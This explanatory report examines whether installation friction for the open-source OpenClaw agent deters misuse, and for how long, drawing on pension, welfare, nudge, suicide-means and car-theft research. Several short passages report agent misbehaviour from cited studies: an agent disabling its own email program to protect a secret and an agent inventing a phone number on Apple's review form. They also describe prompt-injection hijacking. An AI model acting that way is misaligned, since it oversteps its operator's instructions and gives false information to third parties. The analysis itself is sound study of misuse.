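# Does setup friction limit the misuse of autonomous AI agents, and for how long?

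## What is setup friction, and what counts as misuse of an agent?

An autonomous AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human input. People might ask an agent to clear an inbox or to build a phone app and submit it to an app store, but they might also ask it to write fraudulent messages and answer whoever replies. Setup friction is the time, skill, money and annoyance it takes to get an agent running for the first time. OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers, has had a lot of setup friction, which may have deterred some people who would have used it to do harm. Whether it did, and how long such an effect can last, depends on what makes installation difficult and for whom.

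### The model, the harness and the accounts

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists memory and tools as the minimum that must surround a model for it to count as an agent. Memory carries information from one call of the model to the next, and tools act on the outside world. The surrounding software runs in a loop, passing the user's instruction to the model, carrying out the action the model picks, and returning the result to the model. Engineers increasingly call this software the harness. OpenClaw is a harness and contains no model. Gordon explains in *‘Raise a lobster’* (2026) that the user picks a model from an AI company, and OpenClaw adds instructions for splitting a goal into subtasks, connections to other software, and a memory.

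Accounts are an easily overlooked part of an agent's setup. An agent sends email from somebody's address and publishes apps under somebody's developer account. This matters because different companies control access to different parts of the setup. The model provider can refuse a request or cut off the customer, and the mail service, bank or app store can close the account the agent uses. But once people have downloaded an open-source harness, nobody can recall it. The same is true of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission.

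### A first installation, step by step

The agent needs a computer, preferably one that stays on. A laptop the user already owns costs nothing extra, but by default an agent installed there can reach all the files and logins on it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers try to break a handful of OpenClaw agents over two weeks, and ran the agents on rented virtual machines to avoid exposing anyone's own computer. According to OpenClaw's *DigitalOcean* guide, renting a small server from that company costs about $6 a month, and preparing it takes about 20 minutes. The user connects to the server from a command line, updates the operating system, and creates a separate user account to run the agent. These steps are routine for someone who has done them before, but someone who has never used a command line can get stuck at any of them.

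The user next needs the runtime, Node.js, a free program that runs code in the language OpenClaw is written in. A single pasted command can now start the whole installation, and OpenClaw's *Getting started* guide says users can start their first chat in about five minutes.

The agent then needs access to a model, usually through an API key. This is a secret string that identifies a paying customer to the model's provider, which charges by the amount of text processed. An earlier version of OpenClaw's guide listed such a key as a requirement. The current installer also looks for an existing login to Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and tests whether it works, so people who already use those products can mostly skip this step. A user can also avoid the provider by running an open-weight model at home. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* shows a configuration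 that requires no key but does require a graphics card with enough memory.

To reach the agent from a phone, the user connects a messaging channel. For the chat app Telegram, according to OpenClaw's *Telegram setup* guide, the user creates a bot account, copies its token into OpenClaw, restarts the background service, sends the bot a message, and approves a pairing code within an hour. This is free, but it requires switching back and forth between two programs, and a beginner who gets no reply may not know which one has failed.

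A careless user can skip the work of setting permissions. By default, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on its host machine without asking for approval, which its developers describe as an intentional choice for a single trusted user. Restricting the agent takes thought and some knowledge of what the settings do. This work is part of a good installation, but someone who wants to harm strangers may not worry enough about what the agent might do to bother with it.

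The last part of setup is installing add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills. One command installs a skill from a public registry in seconds. OpenClaw advises users to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and to read them first, which takes longer and requires users to be able to judge code.

OpenClaw's developers say it takes five minutes to get a working chat window. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, needed about eight person-hours and $50 in model fees to prepare an OpenClaw agent that could build an iPhone app and submit it to Apple. The difference comes more from the agent's task than from OpenClaw's installer. The eight hours covered a virtual machine and accounts for email, code hosting and Apple's developer programme. They also covered a system for recording everything the agent did, which a spammer could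 skip. Shapira and colleagues had similar trouble. Their agents often got stuck, and setting up email accounts took considerable human help. The software engineer U-Zyn Chua, in *Who is OpenClaw for?*, praised the guided installer but added that "the real setup starts after that."

A misuser generally needs an agent equipped for a particular job, so the eight hours are a better estimate of the relevant setup time than the five minutes. That estimate is also becoming outdated, since both research teams worked in the first half of 2026. When chatting with the agent didn't fix a problem, Shapira and colleagues used coding agents, which usually did better. The current version of OpenClaw has a command that diagnoses a broken installation and offers to pass the diagnosis to a coding agent. People who lack the skill to install OpenClaw can also pay for help. Gordon reports that engineers in China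 were charging 500 yuan ($72) to install it in person.

Ordinary users complained about installation. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw by what the writer cared about and whether the writer got it. Of the six groups, the need was met least often in posts about who can use the agent at all (42.8%), and 44.7% of the posts in that group concerned installing the agent, logging in and getting it ready. One user who had finished setting it up still found it "annoying as hell to setup." The study shows that the friction was real, but not how many people it stopped, because it counted posts and people who gave up quietly wrote none.

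### What remains once the agent runs

Setup friction ends when the agent first runs successfully. Many other obstacles to doing harm remain after that, so their effects don't count as effects of setup friction.

The model may refuse, as one agent did in the trial by Shapira and colleagues when asked to help forge the sender of an email. The provider may ban the customer. Chua reports that Anthropic banned accounts for running OpenClaw on flat-rate subscriptions, which pushed users towards paying for each use. Other companies guard the accounts that the agent acts through. In the iPhone experiment, Apple's software blocked simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as the one for approving a login code, and a human had to step in.

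An agent costs money for as long as it runs. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on the iPhone experiment, of which $25 went on developing the app and the other 97.5% on having the agent check whether Apple had reviewed it yet. A Reddit user quoted by Ma and colleagues discovered that OpenClaw was making 48 paid check-ins a day just to see whether anything was scheduled. OpenClaw's *API usage and costs* page describes a status command that estimates the price of the last reply, but the user has to think to run it.

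Removing setup friction does not make a novice competent at using an agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) gave 31 people who were new to agents two commercial products, Operator and Manus, which run on the companies' own computers and need no installation. The participants mostly finished the tasks, which the researchers had picked for being simple, but they misjudged what the agents could do and were overwhelmed by the volume of messages.

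The remaining obstacles have little to do with software. Fraudsters have to find people to defraud, and thieves have to turn stolen data or goods into money, usually through a buyer or a bank account that doesn't lead back to them. Both risk arrest. An agent may help with parts of this, but making the agent easier to install doesn't directly change any of it.

A little algebra shows where setup friction can make a difference. Let *F* be the cost of setting up, paid once, and *n* the number of times the person means to use the agent for harm. For each attempt, let *g* be the expected gain, *c* the running cost, and *r* the expected cost of getting caught, meaning the chance of it multiplied by how bad it would be. Someone who weighs these things goes ahead when

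*n*(*g* − *c* − *r*) > *F*.

If the bracket is negative, the person stays away however easy installation becomes. If *n* is large, *F* hardly matters. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about app-store spam, where a spammer sets up once and spreads the cost over every later submission. Valuing their eight hours at an illustrative $25 each and adding the $50 in fees gives $250, which is a lot for one fake app but only 50 cents each for five hundred. Friction therefore changes the decision only for people whose total gain, before subtracting setup, is positive but less than *F*. People don't actually do this calculation, and a tedious evening may put off someone who would have gained by going ahead, so the inequality is a guide to where friction should have the largest effect.

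### Misuse, hijacking and unsanctioned behaviour

Misuse means that the agent's own operator uses it to harm others. The operator is the person who configures the agent and controls what it may do. Shapira and colleagues call this person the "owner" and anyone else who interacts with the agent a "non-owner". News coverage of dangerous agents often mixes misuse with two other problems.

In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of someone else's agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) distinguishes this from harmful misoperation, in which there is no attacker and the agent turns a vague request into a damaging action that its user never intended. Misoperation belongs to a wider class, unsanctioned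 behaviour, which covers anything harmful an agent does without or against instructions. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent disabled its own email program to try to protect a secret.

In the iPhone experiment, the agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form. Nobody had told it to, so this was unsanctioned behaviour by an agent with honest operators. If a spammer had ordered it to enter false contact details, the same act would have been misuse. Breaking a provider's terms, as the people with flat-rate subscriptions did, counts as misuse only if it harms someone.

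Setup friction affects misuse and hijacking differently. Someone who wants to misuse an agent has to install it first. A hijacker needs only a web page and a victim who has already installed an agent, so difficult setup can reduce hijacking only by leaving fewer agents to hijack. The two can overlap, since a criminal who uses one agent to hijack others is misusing that agent.

### Who might be stopped, and by what kind of obstacle

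Would-be misusers differ in how much trouble they will put up with. A *casual* misuser acts on a grudge, a dare or curiosity, and loses interest if setup takes an evening. An *opportunistic* misuser wants money or some other advantage and uses whatever cheap method is at hand. A *determined* misuser has a fixed aim, or lives off crime, and will learn, pay or steal to get past an obstacle. These categories describe persistence, not skill. A bored software engineer can be a casual misuser who has OpenClaw running in five minutes, while a determined misuser with no technical knowledge can hire someone for $72. In the inequality, casual misusers have a small *n* and determined ones have a large *n* or a large *g*, so friction should mainly affect casual misusers and some opportunistic ones.

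Incidental friction is difficulty that nobody intended, such as OpenClaw's need for a recent version of Node.js. Deliberate friction is difficulty that somebody added to reduce harm, such as a waiting period or an identity check. OpenClaw's pairing code is a small example, since it keeps strangers from giving orders to someone else's agent. The distinction affects how long an obstacle lasts, because developers who want more users have a strong reason to remove incidental friction, whereas somebody wants to keep deliberate friction. For an honest user, either kind can be what behavioural economists call sludge, which is paperwork, waiting and other hassle that makes it harder for people to get what they want or are entitled to.

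Packaging removes incidental friction by turning software that takes skill to install into something a novice can start, such as an installer, a hosted service or a consumer app. For example, DigitalOcean sells a server that sets up OpenClaw with one click. The packaging lag is the time from a tool's first public release to the first version that a novice can start unaided, which excludes versions that need an engineer to come and set them up. People may disagree about when the lag ends, because a one-line command looks easy enough to a programmer but may not to someone who doesn't know where to type it.

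Finally, a person who gives up on an agent may still try to cause the same harm another way. Criminologists call it displacement when blocked offenders switch to another method, target, time or place. If someone abandons OpenClaw and writes the same scam messages by hand, the friction has prevented only the additional harm the agent would have done.

### Two claims to test

The first claim is that setup difficulty prevents a meaningful amount of harm. For that to be true, there must be people who meet four conditions, each of which shrinks the group: they want to misuse an agent, they could get past all the later obstacles, installation stops them, and they don't then do about as much damage some other way.

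The second claim is that setup difficulty does this for long enough to matter. Even a short packaging lag spares some victims. The lag matters much more if banks, mail services and model providers use the time to add obstacles that will remain after installation becomes easy.

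## Why do small hassles change behaviour, by how much, and whom do they stop?

Small hassles sometimes deter far more people than they would if people weighed hassle the way they weigh money. If they did, an hour of tedious installation would deter about as many people as a modest fee. At one American company, having to fill in a form or make a phone call kept about half of new staff out of a pension plan, at least for their first year. By contrast, redesigned letters from government agencies usually change what only one or two people in a hundred do. Knowing why hassle deters people helps us guess where installing an agent falls in that range.

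### A threshold model

Let *v* be everything a person expects to gain from misusing an agent, *c* everything the misuse will cost apart from setup (including the risk of arrest), and *f* the setup friction. The person goes ahead if

*v* > *c* + *f*.

This is the earlier inequality with the letters rearranged. The setup cost is now *f*, which frees *F* for its usual meaning in statistics: *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose *v* is *x* or less. If *N* people are considering misuse, the number who attempt it is

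*N*[1 − *F*(*c* + *f*)].

Without friction it would be *N*[1 − *F*(*c*)], so friction stops the *N*[*F*(*c* + *f*) − *F*(*c*)] people whose expected gain lies between *c* and *c* + *f*.

The number of people a small hassle stops depends on how many expect to gain only slightly more than their costs. Suppose 1,000 people each face a base cost of $200, and their expected gains are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. Without friction, 800 of them would act, and a hassle equivalent to an extra $50 in costs would stop 50 of those. If 400 of the 1,000 instead expected to gain between $200 and $250, the same hassle would stop all 400. An obstacle's size alone is therefore a poor guide to its effect.

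Small hassles stop the people with the least to gain, but those people wouldn't necessarily do the least damage. When people steal for a living, larger gains usually mean more damage. But someone with a passing grudge may expect to gain very little from forging an email that gets the victim fired.

### Why people put off things that are worth doing

The threshold model assumes that people weigh drawbacks and benefits correctly. People with present bias give extra weight to whatever happens now, so a small hassle can stop them even when they would gain from acting.

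Suppose a working agent would bring someone $10 a day, and setting it up takes an unpleasant evening that the person would pay $30 to avoid. A month of use brings in $300, so the setup is clearly worth it. But suppose the person also gives everything after today only 70% of its full weight. Putting the setup off until tomorrow makes the unpleasantness feel like $21 instead of $30, a gain of $9. Waiting also loses a day's income, but that $10 would come later, so it feels like only $7. The person therefore waits. The calculation is the same every day, so the person never sets up the agent, despite sincerely planning each evening to do it tomorrow.

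More generally, if *β* is the weight on the future and *d* the gain lost with each day of delay, the person keeps procrastinating as long as

*f*(1 − *β*) > *βd*.

With these numbers, the person starts today only if the hassle is below about $23. An installer that cuts the hassle from $30 to $20 therefore gets them to start today, although it saves only $10 on something worth hundreds.

Procrastination should affect casual misusers most. A fraudster who loses $200 with each idle day won't put off a $30 chore. Somebody who is angry at a former colleague loses very little by waiting, and may become less angry in the meantime.

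### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up, because nobody has counted the people who would misuse an agent or measured how many of them give up during installation. Harm is in arbitrary units per year.

| Group | People | Harm each | Harm without friction | Share stopped | People stopped | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 80% | 7,200 | 7,200 |
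| Opportunistic | 950 | 20 | 19,000 | 30% | 285 | 5,700 |
| Determined | 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 2% | 1 | 1,000 |
| All | 10,000 | | 78,000 | | 7,486 | 13,900 |

Attempts fall by about 75%, but harm falls by only about 18%, so judging the friction by the number of misusers would make it seem about four times as effective as it is. The people who get through are more harmful on average, which raises the mean harm per active misuser from 7.8 units to 25.5.

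If packaging removes the friction after three months, and harm would otherwise have been spread evenly over the year, friction prevents a quarter of 13,900 units and reduces the year's harm by about 4.5%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Fall in the year's harm if friction lasts all year | If it lasts three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 4.5% |
| Friction stops every casual misuser | 20.1% | 5.0% |
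| Friction stops 60% of opportunistic misusers | 25.1% | 6.3% |
| Friction stops 20% of determined misusers | 29.4% | 7.3% |
| Each determined misuser does 100 units of harm | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| Each determined misuser does 10,000 units of harm | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Half the prevented harm happens anyway by other means | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The share of casual misusers who give up has little effect on total harm, even though it accounts for nearly all the fall in attempts. Casual misusers do 11.5% of the harm in this example, so stopping all of them would prevent at most that much. Determined misusers do 64%. The reduction in harm depends mainly on how much damage the worst few people do and whether friction stops any of them, and we know least about both.

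Timing matters just as much. A new tool has few users at first, and if only a tenth of the year's harm would have fallen in the first three months, the saving drops from 4.5% to 1.8%. It can also shrink to almost nothing if each misuser has a single act in mind and waits for the easy version, because friction then only delays the harm. The saving grows if banks and mail services use the three months to prepare safeguards that they wouldn't otherwise have had ready. If those safeguards cut harm by 10% for the rest of the year, the total reduction rises from 4.5% to about 12%, with most of it coming from the safeguards.

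### A pension form, a student-aid form and food assistance

The best-known evidence that a small hassle can have a large effect comes from a 401(k), a retirement savings plan run through the employer. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed how its staff joined the plan. Until April 1998, employees had to fill in a form or phone the plan's administrator to join, authorise a deduction from their pay, choose how much to contribute and pick the investments. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically at 3% of pay unless they opted out.

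Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the company began signing employees up for the plan with people hired in the year after. When each group had been there for 3 to 15 months, 37% of those who had to sign themselves up were in the plan, compared with 86% of those the company had signed up.

This wasn't a randomised experiment, and on the same day the company also stopped making new staff wait a year before they could join. To check whether that explained the difference, Madrian and Shea compared two groups of staff who had to sign up for themselves, one of which had been allowed to join early. After 15 to 27 months, participation in the two groups was 48.7% and 49.4%, so early eligibility made almost no difference.

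Automatic enrolment seems to get more people saving than the usual encouragements do. Madrian and Shea estimated that it would raise participation across the whole workforce by 25 percentage points in the long run, assuming that new staff stayed in. Earlier researchers had attributed a rise of 8 to 12 points to financial education at work. In a separate 1995 study, the economist Leslie Papke found an effect of about 10 points for employers who add 50 cents to every dollar saved, but it vanished once she allowed for other differences between companies.

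Still, 49 points overstates the effect of the hassle alone. Many employees took the default as advice from the company. About three-quarters of the automatically enrolled participants were still contributing exactly 3%, a rate few people had picked when choosing for themselves, and some of them would have joined anyway and saved more. Hassle doesn't explain why people willing to fill in the form would save less.

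Many of the people who hadn't joined did so later. The group with 37% participation in mid-1998 had reached 49% a year later, and among employees who had to sign up, participation kept rising over roughly the first ten years of service. Madrian and Shea link this to the economics of procrastination. For some of these employees, the form only delayed joining. If setup friction delayed a misuser in the same way, the harm would come later.

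Beginners may lack knowledge of what to do or help in doing it, and randomised trials have tested the two separately. In a trial published in 2012, Eric Bettinger and colleagues worked with the tax-preparation company H&R Block, whose staff already had most of the figures needed for the American student-aid form. Some low-income families got an estimate of the aid they could expect and help completing the form on the spot, while others got only the estimate. Among high-school seniors whose families got the help, the share who completed two years of college within three years rose from 28% to 36%. Information alone brought no such improvement. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) place this trial and automatic enrolment among the interventions with large effects, and contrast them with milder ones, such as electronic filing, that had little or no effect.

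Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-up and Targeting*, did find an effect of information. They studied 30,000 elderly Americans who probably qualified for SNAP, the federal programme that helps people buy food, but weren't receiving it. Over nine months, 6% of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those told that they probably qualified and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. The offer of help therefore added more than the information did, but more than four in five of the people who received both still didn't enrol.

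### Why the averages disagree

These cases are famous, and famous cases tend to have unusually large effects, so researchers have tried to estimate the average effect of nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave the options and their prices the same. Their estimates range from a moderate effect to none.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected every trial that two American nudge units had run, including the failures. These units work with federal agencies and city governments to test behavioural ideas on public services. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people doing the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 papers from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

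The academic trials were smaller, with a median of 484 people in each group that received a nudge, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. A small trial can produce a statistically significant result only if the measured effect is large, and researchers and journals often don't publish results that aren't significant. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to this selection and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves.

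The 1.4 points shouldn't be applied to software installation, though. The government trials mostly used reminders, simpler wording and comparisons with other people, sent by letter or email. DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that changed a default, and they note that institutional constraints largely prevented the units from testing more default changes. Their figure is a good estimate of the effect of a better letter, but installing an agent involves quite a different sort of obstacle.

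*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 450 effects from over 200 studies and reported an average of *d* = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. This means that the groups being compared differed by a bit less than half a standard deviation, a measure of the ordinary spread between people. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unfavourable results are missing, and the average fell to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion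 about attempts to reduce emissions without paying people.

Some nudges may change behaviour even if the average effect is near zero. Maier and colleagues found strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that supply information. For nudges that rearrange the options, such as defaults, they estimated an effect of 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43, so they called the evidence undecided. Szaszi and colleagues are otherwise sceptical but make an exception for defaults.

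Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the correction itself. Of the published effects, 91% are positive. The models behind the corrections assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, many nudges must have backfired and gone unpublished. But the same data would appear if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked very well and hardly any backfired. Even under the critics' own models, the true effects that are positive average between 0.26 and 0.44.

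Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, think that nobody should have averaged the effects in the collection. The largest effect on food choices, *d* = 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when the staff served bigger portions. Averaging that effect with the effect of a vegetarian menu's layout yields a number that describes neither. They add that making something easier to do often has a big effect on whether people do it.

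I find this last criticism the most persuasive here, because we need trials in which somebody made an action harder, rather than the effect of the average nudge.

*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) covers 184 randomised field trials that measured what people actually did. The average effect was about the same size in the 144 trials that reduced friction (0.29) as in the 40 that added it (0.26). Trials that changed how much effort something took had the largest average effect of any kind, 0.52.

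Only nine of those effort trials made things harder. Their average effect was 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.69). By the usual conversion, if half of a group would otherwise act, an effect of 0.36 lowers that to about 34%, with an interval from 49% down to 22%. The true effect may be smaller, since one correction for publication bias reduced Luo and colleagues' overall average to zero, although another raised it slightly, to 0.33.

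### Who gives up first?

An obstacle that stops a third of people could stop those who matter most or those who matter least. Economists have studied whom hassles stop in welfare programmes, where they use the term "ordeal" for a hassle that people must go through to get a benefit.

In 1982 Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser proposed that ordeals, such as queues, could improve a programme by deterring the people who need it least. A two-hour queue costs $120 in lost earnings for someone who could earn $60 an hour, but $20 for someone who could earn $10 an hour. If the help is worth $100 to each of them, only the poorer person queues. The time spent queuing is wasted, but in their model the better targeting is worth more than the lost time.

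Behavioural economists have argued the opposite, that paperwork may drive away those in greatest need because people who are poor, ill or overwhelmed may find it hardest. Deshpande and Li show in an appendix that the conventional model can also give this result, without assuming that anyone is irrational. If the ordeal takes mental effort instead of time, the least able applicants find it hardest and drop out first.

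Deshpande and Li tested this using the closures of 118 Social Security offices in the United States. These offices help people apply for disability benefits but don't make the medical decisions, so a closure makes applying harder without changing who qualifies. The researchers compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later.

After the closures, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. An application was therefore about 7% less likely to succeed than before (0.84 / 0.90 ≈ 0.93). The success rate would have risen if the closures had mainly discouraged people who didn't qualify. The biggest declines were among people with little education, low earnings and moderately severe conditions.

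The added hassle was small compared with a benefit that can support someone for years. The average wait at neighbouring offices rose by about five minutes, the drive by ten minutes and the processing of a claim by three and a half days. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the lost applications to crowding at the neighbouring offices and only 4% to the longer drive. They calculate that people on the margin of applying behaved as if their time were worth $100 an hour. That is implausible for people who earn so little, unless something besides time was putting them off.

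The food-assistance trial suggests the opposite. People who enrolled because they were given information or help received lower benefits, and were less sick, than those who enrolled without either. The obstacles had therefore been holding back people with somewhat less need, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo still think their results are consistent with needier people facing greater obstacles to choosing well. An experiment in Indonesia by Alatas and colleagues, which Deshpande and Li summarise, also supports Nichols and Zeckhauser's prediction. When households had to apply in person for a welfare programme instead of being enrolled automatically, richer households dropped out disproportionately.

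These findings may differ because the hassles demanded different things. Applying in person in Indonesia mostly took time. When a Social Security office closed, applicants lost someone who could explain long forms about medication and work history. Even then, the people with the most severe conditions were not the most likely to give up. Deshpande and Li find that the closures did more good than harm if only those people count as deserving.

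### What carries over to misuse

The selection effect that Nichols and Zeckhauser describe can help welfare reach the neediest, but it is a problem when the aim is to stop the most harmful misusers. An ordeal that selects for people who badly want something will turn casual misusers away and let determined ones through, as in the invented example.

Installing an agent is also more like filling in the disability forms than waiting in a queue. It is easy for a programmer and hard for a beginner, whatever their intentions, so it screens mainly by technical skill. If skilled misusers do more damage, setup friction lets through the more harmful ones. It also turns away many honest beginners.

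The student-aid and food-assistance trials, which compared giving people information with giving them help, suggest that doing the setup for users will bring in more people than a clearer installation guide would. A hosted service does this, as does a coding agent that repairs a broken installation. An agent that comes already running on a phone goes further and resembles automatic enrolment, except that users must still decide to commit fraud. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option, so easy installation should mostly let people act on intentions they already have and create few new ones.

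Other differences make the welfare and pension studies a poor guide to how much setup friction would reduce misuse. An employee who doesn't join the company's plan can't easily get the employer's contribution elsewhere, whereas a scammer who fails to set up an agent can write the messages by hand. Most people in these studies were also lukewarm or confused about what they were deciding, and a misuser may be neither.

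With those reservations, the studies can serve as a rough check on the invented percentages. In the pension plan, participation was 86% when employees were automatically enrolled and 37% when they had to sign up themselves. That is a fall of 57%, partly because the default looked like a recommendation. The nine trials that added effort imply a fall of about a third from a starting rate of 50%. The office closures, which added a little hassle to an already burdensome application, cut applications by 10%. All three falls are smaller than the 80% assumed for casual misusers. Lowering that figure to 57%, setting the figure for opportunistic misusers at 10% and leaving the figure for determined ones at 2% gives a 10.3% reduction in the year's harm if the friction lasts, and 2.6% if it disappears after three months.

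None of these studies looked at people who were trying to hurt someone. Such people might be more persistent than someone filling in a pension form, or they might be acting on a passing impulse. Only evidence about them can settle which.

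## Do small obstacles stop people who intend harm?

Small obstacles can stop people who intend something dangerous or illegal, but how many they stop, and for how long, varies widely. A €50 device roughly halved thefts of small cars in the Netherlands and kept working for about ten years. By contrast, when the American government cut off the ingredients of methamphetamine in 1995, the drug's price tripled but returned to its old level within four months. Much of the difference depends on whether people are acting on impulse and whether they have another way to get what they want. It also depends on whether someone can profit from getting past the obstacle, and how easily the method spreads.

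### Acts that depend on a passing urge

The best evidence on impulse comes from suicide prevention. People in a suicidal crisis are nothing like people who want to defraud someone, so the comparison covers only how delay affects an urge that may pass. According to *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, these crises are usually short, so restricting access to a common method may delay an attempt until the danger is over. The opposing view, the substitution hypothesis, is that people will turn to another method, which is a form of displacement.

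British homes once used highly toxic gas made from coal. Suppliers began switching to less toxic gas in 1958, and the psychiatrist Norman Kreitman described what followed in a 1976 paper, *The Coal Gas Story*. A systematic review, *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, gives the figures for England and Wales. Between 1962–63 and 1970–71, suicides involving gas fell from 10.4 to 1.75 per 100,000 people, and all suicides fell by a third, from 24.15 to 16.15. Subtracting gas suicides from the total shows that suicides by all other methods rose only from 13.75 to 14.40, which offset about 8% of the fall in gas suicides.

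This is the usual account. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, for example, describes a 30% decline in suicides with no compensating increase in other methods. Other figures in the systematic review are less encouraging. Data from a different study show a 28% rise in suicides by other methods in England and Wales. In Scotland, suicides involving gas fell by 4.00 per 100,000 between 1962 and 1975, but all suicides fell by only 0.94, so a rise in other methods offset about three-quarters of the decline. Gas had accounted for a similar share of suicides in both places (43% and 46%), so this doesn't explain the different results. In Northern Ireland, the overall rate fell until 1973 and then rose, and by 1988 it was well above its starting level.

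*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports that after countries restricted toxic gas, suicides by other methods rose in eight countries, fell in two and did not change in three. Most of these findings compare one period with another, so some of the increases may have had nothing to do with the restrictions. Still, the British case is no longer safe to cite as proof that people don't switch methods.

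Changing a country's gas supply is a large intervention, even if nobody at home has to do anything. Britain's limit on painkiller packs is closer to a small hassle. From September 1998, shops could sell only small packs of paracetamol, which stayed cheap and legal. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, discuss a study that found 212 paracetamol deaths a year in England and Wales in the six years before the change and 154 a year in the six years after. That study, *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, nevertheless found little evidence that the rules had caused the fall. It compared the trend with trends in other fatal poisonings, because a fall in all of them would suggest a wider cause.

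In 2013 Keith Hawton and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. Using data from the eleven years after the change, they estimated that deaths were 43% lower than the earlier trend predicted. If they are right, the effect of a minor restriction lasted more than a decade. But *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* notes that Scotland, which had the same rules, did not show the same benefits. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, which draws on Australian hospital records, supports pack limits to reduce harm from impulsive overdoses but suggests they are unlikely to prevent repeat overdoses.

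Waiting periods for guns test delay more directly, and the evidence on them also covers violence against others. Some American states make buyers wait, usually 3 to 14 days, before taking a gun home. In 2017 Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared states over several decades as some adopted or repealed these laws. They estimated that handgun waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7–11%. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* converts the suicide estimate into 22 to 35 fewer gun suicides a year in an average state.

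Later estimates are smaller. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated the effects of gun laws from the fifth year after they took effect. Waiting periods were associated with 2% fewer gun suicides (95% range: 9% fewer to 6% more) and 1% fewer gun homicides (95% range: 13% fewer to 14% more). Most of the earlier range for suicides fits within the new one, but the earlier 17% fall in homicides does not. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* also describes the evidence as better for suicides than for homicides.

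One reason to expect a modest effect is that a waiting period doesn't delay people who already own a gun. Setup friction likewise doesn't delay people who have already installed an agent. Someone who installed one in March to sort email, and who loses their temper with a colleague in June, has nothing left to set up. As more people install agents for ordinary reasons, setup friction will delay fewer people who act on a sudden impulse.

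### A device that stopped joyriders better than professionals

An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that prevents a car from starting without its key. The European Union required one in every new passenger car from October 1998. This created a natural experiment, because whether a car had the device depended on when it was built, not on how attractive it was to thieves. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) compared theft rates for 24 car models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008, controlling for model, car age and calendar year.

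The study reports that the immobiliser cut a car's risk of theft by 72%, or by 46% after subtracting the thefts that shifted to older cars. Both figures are coefficients from a regression on the logarithm of the theft rate, and reading them as percentages overstates the fall. Converted exactly, the 72% becomes 51% and the 46% becomes 37%. Thieves took cars with the device 37% less often than they would have without the rule, and took older cars 30% more often. The estimate for older cars is imprecise, but if it is about right, total theft fell by much less than 37% at first and approached that figure only as the older cars left the road.

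The thieves who gave up don't seem to have turned to similar crimes, since motorcycle thefts also declined. A minority switched to stealing keys, which is slower and riskier.

The effect depended heavily on the kind of car. Thefts fell by about half in the two cheapest classes, by a little over a quarter in the two middle classes, and by 15% among executive cars, a fall too small to distinguish from chance. Police investigators told van Ours and Vollaard that joyriders and people who want a lift home after a night out usually take cheap cars from the street, while professionals steal expensive ones to sell whole or for parts. If so, the immobiliser mostly stopped those with the least to gain, as the threshold model predicts. That inference is indirect, because the data cover the cars but not who stole them.

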